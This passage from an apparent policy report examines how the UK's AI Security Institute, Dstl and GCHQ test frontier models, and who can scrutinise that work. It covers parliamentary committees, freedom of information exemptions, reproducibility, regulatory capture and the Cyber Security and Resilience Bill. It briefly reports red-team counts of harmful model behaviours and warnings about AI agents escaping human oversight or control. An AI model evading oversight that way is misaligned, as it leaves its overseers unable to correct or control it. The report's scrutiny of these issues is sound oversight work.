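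The findings can have more effect on the government's own decisions. The trials of frontier models on public-sector code followed AISI's spring results, and in October Narayan announced that three ministers would lead the use of such models to find weaknesses in government systems. Two pilot programmes had already helped to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister*. Progress on the National Cyber Action Plan was slower. Kendall and Jarvis promised in April to publish it "shortly", and in October Narayan was still saying that it would appear "soon".

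By December the NCSC was publishing its own explanation alongside AISI's results, with the limits of the test and the advice in the same place. Haigh told organisations to take systems off the internet that did not need to be there, disconnect old systems they could not monitor or update, and practise isolating and recovering systems that an attacker had broken into. He also wanted them to deal with weaknesses in internet-connected systems within hours, not days. The government itself is still slower than that. Its central monitoring service had cut the time taken to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight, according to Narayan's October speech.

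## Who can check the agencies' part in the testing?

Parliament and the public can check parts of this work, but nobody outside government can easily see all of it. Different parliamentary committees cover AISI, Dstl and GCHQ, and only GCHQ's committee routinely sees secret material. Freedom of information law applies to AISI and Dstl, but not to GCHQ or the NCSC.

### The committees for AISI and Dstl

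Most House of Commons select committees examine the spending, administration and policy of one government department. AISI's move to the Cabinet Office has made it less clear which committee covers it. The Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee normally covers the Cabinet Office, but the committee for the new business department opened an inquiry into AI safety in October 2026. The AI minister belongs to both departments, so either committee has good reason to question him.

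AISI and senior officials gave evidence on the first day of that inquiry, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). MPs had already heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees and from four AI companies, including on how they work with AISI. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reported that Anthropic's representative told the committee AI could do real harm by helping people create biological or chemical weapons. The committee therefore has reason to ask about Dstl's help too.

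In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable", but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when public and company assessments of a model's safety differ. The committee did not mention Dstl, GCHQ or the NCSC in its summary or its list of ten gaps.

In May 2024 another Commons committee, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had found that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. It asked the next government to name any company that had refused access (Rowe, in *MPs on AI*). MPs have reported on model testing at least twice, but they were mainly concerned with whether AISI could get the models, rather than with who helped to test them.

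The Defence Committee covers the Ministry of Defence and its agencies, including Dstl. Its January 2025 report on AI was about how the armed forces could develop and use the technology. The committee could also ask what Dstl does for AISI, how many people do that work and who pays for it. Its members would find it harder to judge the quality of Dstl's advice, because they do not routinely see classified papers.

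Select committee chairs also question the Prime Minister together in the Liaison Committee, which is useful because AISI advises him directly. At the session on 30 November, Burnham announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street. The cabinet committee may help coordinate AISI and the agencies, but it cannot be an outside check on the government because it is part of it.

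### What the Intelligence and Security Committee may examine

The Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) oversees GCHQ, including the NCSC. The Prime Minister nominates its nine members from both Houses of Parliament, and Parliament appoints them. They take most of their evidence in private and can see classified material.

Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the ISC may examine GCHQ's spending, administration, policy and operations. It can usually examine a particular operation only if it and the Prime Minister agree that the operation is over and of significant national interest, although the Prime Minister can also ask the ISC to consider a matter and GCHQ can volunteer information. The ISC should therefore be able to examine the cost and purpose of GCHQ's help to AISI without difficulty, but it could find it harder to examine a particular test if the test drew on intelligence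 from an operation that was still running.

A minister can stop GCHQ from giving the ISC certain information. The Prime Minister can also require the ISC to leave passages out of a report if publishing them would harm the agencies' work. None of the ISC's main reports from 2023 to 2025 was about testing AI models; they covered China, the agencies' international partnerships and Iran. The reports are weak evidence of what the committee has asked in private.

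The ISC has less power over AISI. It can examine security work elsewhere in government only where a memorandum agreed with the Prime Minister allows it. The original memorandum dates from 2013, ten years before AISI existed. In its 2023 report on China, the ISC complained that ministers had given security responsibilities to departments it did not oversee.

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, also checks GCHQ's use of intrusive powers such as interception. But if a company invited GCHQ staff to test its model, they would probably not need a warrant, and the Commissioner would have no obvious reason to review the test.

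Oversight is probably weakest where work passes between organisations. Suppose a Dstl chemist wrote a question, AISI put it to an unreleased model and GCHQ received the answer. The Defence Committee could ask about the chemist, the business committee about AISI and the ISC about GCHQ, but each would see only part of what happened. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which studies how the government makes security decisions, could examine the whole arrangement, but it would still depend on ministers to provide the secret information.

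### What freedom of information law allows

Anyone can ask a public authority for information under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, and the authority normally has 20 working days to reply. The Act covers AISI as part of a government department and Dstl as part of the Ministry of Defence. The Act's definition of a government department excludes GCHQ by name, so it does not cover GCHQ or the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ.

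AISI can also withhold its correspondence with the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. Section 23 of the Freedom of Information Act exempts information that came from GCHQ or relates to it, even if another department holds it. Officials don't have to show that releasing the information would do harm, and they can refuse to say whether they hold any. Dstl is not on section 23's list of security bodies, so officials usually need another reason to withhold its papers.

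The Act has several other exemptions that could apply to AI testing. For most of them, officials have to release the information unless the public interest in secrecy is greater than the public interest in disclosure:

| Section | What it protects | Do officials have to weigh the public interest? | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about GCHQ and other listed security bodies | No | The NCSC's comments on the design of a cyber range |
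| 24 | Other information that must stay secret to safeguard national security | Yes | A marking scheme for questions about nerve agents |
| 26 | Information that would harm defence | Yes | A Dstl paper that reveals a weakness in protective equipment |
| 27 | Relations with other countries, and information they gave in confidence | Yes | Messages from Washington about access to a model |
| 41 | Information from someone else whose release would be an unlawful breach of confidence | No, but a court would consider it in deciding whether the breach was unlawful | A developer's private description of its safeguards |
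| 43 | Trade secrets and commercial interests | Yes | The planned release date of a model |

If someone asked how many Dstl and NCSC staff were on loan to AISI, officials could use section 23 to refuse the NCSC figure without giving any reason beyond its connection with GCHQ. To withhold the Dstl figure, they would normally have to explain what harm releasing it could do and why secrecy was in the public interest. That would be difficult for a single number, so the Dstl figure is probably easier to get.

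A testing agreement between AISI and a company may also have limited protection from disclosure. Section 41 covers only information that the authority obtained from someone else, and the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, does not normally consider a jointly negotiated contract to be such information. Officials could still use section 43, but they would have to weigh the public interest. They could also black out the technical details and release the rest, which might include whether Dstl or GCHQ staff may use the model.

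Broad freedom of information requests are likely to fail because a government department can refuse a request if finding the information would cost more than £600, which the rules treat as 24 hours of work. A request for every email between AISI and Dstl could easily exceed this limit, but a request for their current written agreement probably would not.

Someone whose freedom of information request is refused can ask for an internal review, then complain to the Information Commissioner and finally appeal to a tribunal. The refusal is poor evidence of what the agencies do, because departments may cite sections 23 and 24 of the Freedom of Information Act as alternatives, without disclosing which one applies, to avoid revealing whether a security body was involved.

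### Can outsiders trust tests they cannot repeat?

Raconteur reported criticism of AISI's methods before AISI published its detailed cyber results for 2026. Testing bodies in different countries used different methods, so some critics argued that the results could not show whether a model was safe. OpenAI and Anthropic had also objected to differences between the British and American tests.

Raconteur reported that AISI had tested 22 anonymised models with 1.8 million attempts to make them misbehave, and had found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is about one for every 29 attempts, but nobody could use this average to choose a safer model, because one model may have failed far more often than another.

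The agencies' part in the testing is harder to check because their expertise is secret. If a Dstl scientist marked a model's answer wrongly, outside chemists could not see the answer or the reasoning, and the error could go uncorrected for years.

The argument for some secrecy is that it makes tests more reliable by keeping the questions out of models' training. Outsiders can repeat part of the process because AISI's testing software, Inspect, is open source. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. They can check the software and run their own questions on it, but they can't judge from this whether AISI's secret questions are good.

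The government could narrow this gap by asking a few security-cleared scientists from outside AISI and Dstl to re-mark a sample of answers without seeing the original marks. It could then publish how often the two sets of marks agreed, but not the answers themselves. This would not satisfy people who distrust everyone with a clearance, but it would reveal a marking scheme that gave inconsistent results.

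### Does AISI depend too much on the companies?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI can no longer take its access to models for granted. Relying on companies' goodwill can also affect a tester's judgement. Rif Saurous of METR, the nonprofit evaluator, told a California Senate hearing that auditors were under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so the companies would keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported the remark alongside a California expert panel's proposal that state officials consider assigning evaluations to auditors instead of letting companies choose their own auditors.

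Saurous was not talking about AISI, which differs in that taxpayers fund it, so it does not depend on companies' fees. It has also published results that the companies supplying the models may not have welcomed. But it still needs access to each company's next model, and outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever softened or delayed a finding to protect that access.

In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee asked for better governance and more transparency at the institute and its host department. It wanted to reduce the broader risk of "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. Officials can come to share an industry's assumptions without anyone acting improperly, especially when the same few people move between government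 and companies.

Matt Clifford recently made such a move. He was vice-chair of the institute's advisory board in 2023 and later advised the Prime Minister on AI. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about Clifford's new global lobbying role at Anthropic (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She thought the role created a clear conflict of interest with his position as chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Her complaint was not about AISI, which did not name Clifford when it described its board in June 2026.

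Dstl and the NCSC could make AISI's judgements more independent, because their staff do not need an AI company's approval to do most of their work. A Dstl scientist who thought a model was dangerous would have less to lose by insisting that it was. This helps only if the scientist's view reaches ministers without AISI changing it, and no official has described how that would work.

### Does working with the agencies narrow AISI's attention?

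If AISI did turn towards security under Beaumont, as Hersey thought, it may pay less attention to harms that nobody intends, because staff from security agencies are used to looking for enemies. For example, an AI system that treats job applicants unfairly could affect millions of people and still fall outside GCHQ's concerns.

The Lords committee had argued almost the opposite in 2024, that the government was too worried about human extinction and should concentrate on more immediate security risks such as cyber-attacks, terrorism and child sexual exploitation material, as IT Pro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’* reported. For anyone who agreed with the committee, closer work with the NCSC was an improvement. The threat has also grown since then. Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than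 in the previous six months combined, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*.

AISI also considers risks that don't depend on a criminal or an enemy state. In its letter to Burnham on 29 November, it warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The criticism is more accurate about bias and freedom of speech, which the government explicitly excluded in February 2025. But ministers announced that decision, and there is no public evidence that Dstl or GCHQ asked for it.

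### Does GCHQ have mixed interests?

GCHQ both protects computers and breaks into them. If a model finds a weakness in a piece of software, GCHQ might want the maker to fix it, or might want to keep it secret and use it to gather intelligence. This concern is an inference from GCHQ's legal powers. None of the critics above accuses GCHQ of this, and there is no public evidence that it has influenced what AISI discloses.

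In 2018 GCHQ published its process for deciding what to do with the software weaknesses it finds. The default is to tell the maker, but officials can keep a weakness secret if they judge that its value to intelligence outweighs the risk to the public. This only partly answers the concern, because outsiders can read the policy but cannot check individual decisions, and it is unclear whether the process covers weaknesses that a model finds in an AISI test.

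AISI's separation from GCHQ offers some protection, because the body that can report a finding to a company is not part of an agency that might want to exploit it. The protection would be stronger if AISI published a rule on who can delay a disclosure and for how long.

### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The government's main legal change is the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and the technology companies they rely on. At the start of December 2026, the Bill was not yet law because both Houses still had to agree on the same text. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

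Organisations covered by the Bill would have to notify regulators and the NCSC of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller report within 72 hours. The duty would include significant incidents that compromised a system's security without immediately disrupting a service.

MPs and peers tried to bring AI further into the Bill. In February 2026 the Conservative spokesman Ben Spencer proposed that the reporting rules take account of new kinds of failure in machine-learning systems, even if someone had prevented the harm (TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026)). In the Lords, Lionel Tarassenko sought amendments on statutory powers for AISI, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. Those powers do not appear in Business Quarter's account of the Bill in late November, so they may not have survived, but the account does not list every change.

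On 12 October, Narayan promised to look at reporting for serious AI incidents and near misses. In IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, criticised the promise, saying there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". A week later, the government tabled an amendment to help it understand how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. The amendment answered part of Polo's criticism, but more detailed regulations and a consultation with industry were still to come, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

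Commentators disagree about how broad the new power is. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a narrower power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. If Miller is right, the power would not give AISI access to models before their release, because it would apply only after an incident. Miller's account is the later one, and the clause may have changed between the two.

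Miller, whose company sells AI security, complained that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. When Onwurah asked the minister in the Commons for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her. Even under a strong version of the clause, the government would mainly learn more about companies, and the public would learn no more about what Dstl or GCHQ does in a test.

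### A separate regulator

The business committee called for a much larger change, with an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator distinct from AISI. The regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause risky training and testing, and delay or ban a model's release (Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*). Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and AISI would supply the technical evidence. The recommendations do not bind the government. It normally replies to a select committee within two months, which would mean by mid-January 2027.

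A legal right of access would make AISI less dependent on goodwill, but AISI could lose some of the help it now receives, such as private details of companies' safeguards. A company that had to hand over a model might provide only what the law required. Keeping the regulator separate from AISI could limit this problem, since AISI's staff could continue to work with a company's engineers while someone else enforced the rules.

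If a regulator blocked a model on the basis of Dstl's classified judgement, the company would want to challenge the evidence. British courts can hear secret evidence in closed sessions, where a security-cleared lawyer represents the interests of the excluded party. That would give the company some protection, but the lawyer could not freely discuss the evidence with the company's engineers, who might be the only people able to spot a mistake in it.

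### A role for AISI beyond early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to depend less on seeing models first. They propose that it help build a British industry of independent AI testers by developing Inspect into a common standard and helping to decide what testers must be able to do before they can assess AI for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies other kinds of testing organisation, could then approve the companies that qualify. They also want AISI to do more research on verifying AI systems and on identifying and tracing what AI agents do.

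More independent testers would make AISI's public results easier to check, and some could use the NCSC's advice without seeing its secrets. But they could not easily take over tests that rely on classified knowledge of weapons, so Dstl's contribution would be as hard to check as it is now. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that the industry role would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate, and that AISI must avoid overstretching its technical staff.

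The government has moved partly in this direction. Burnham wants an international agreement under which independent experts can check how developers manage risks. AISI was due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. AISI has not received a new legal power or a formal change of mandate for this work.
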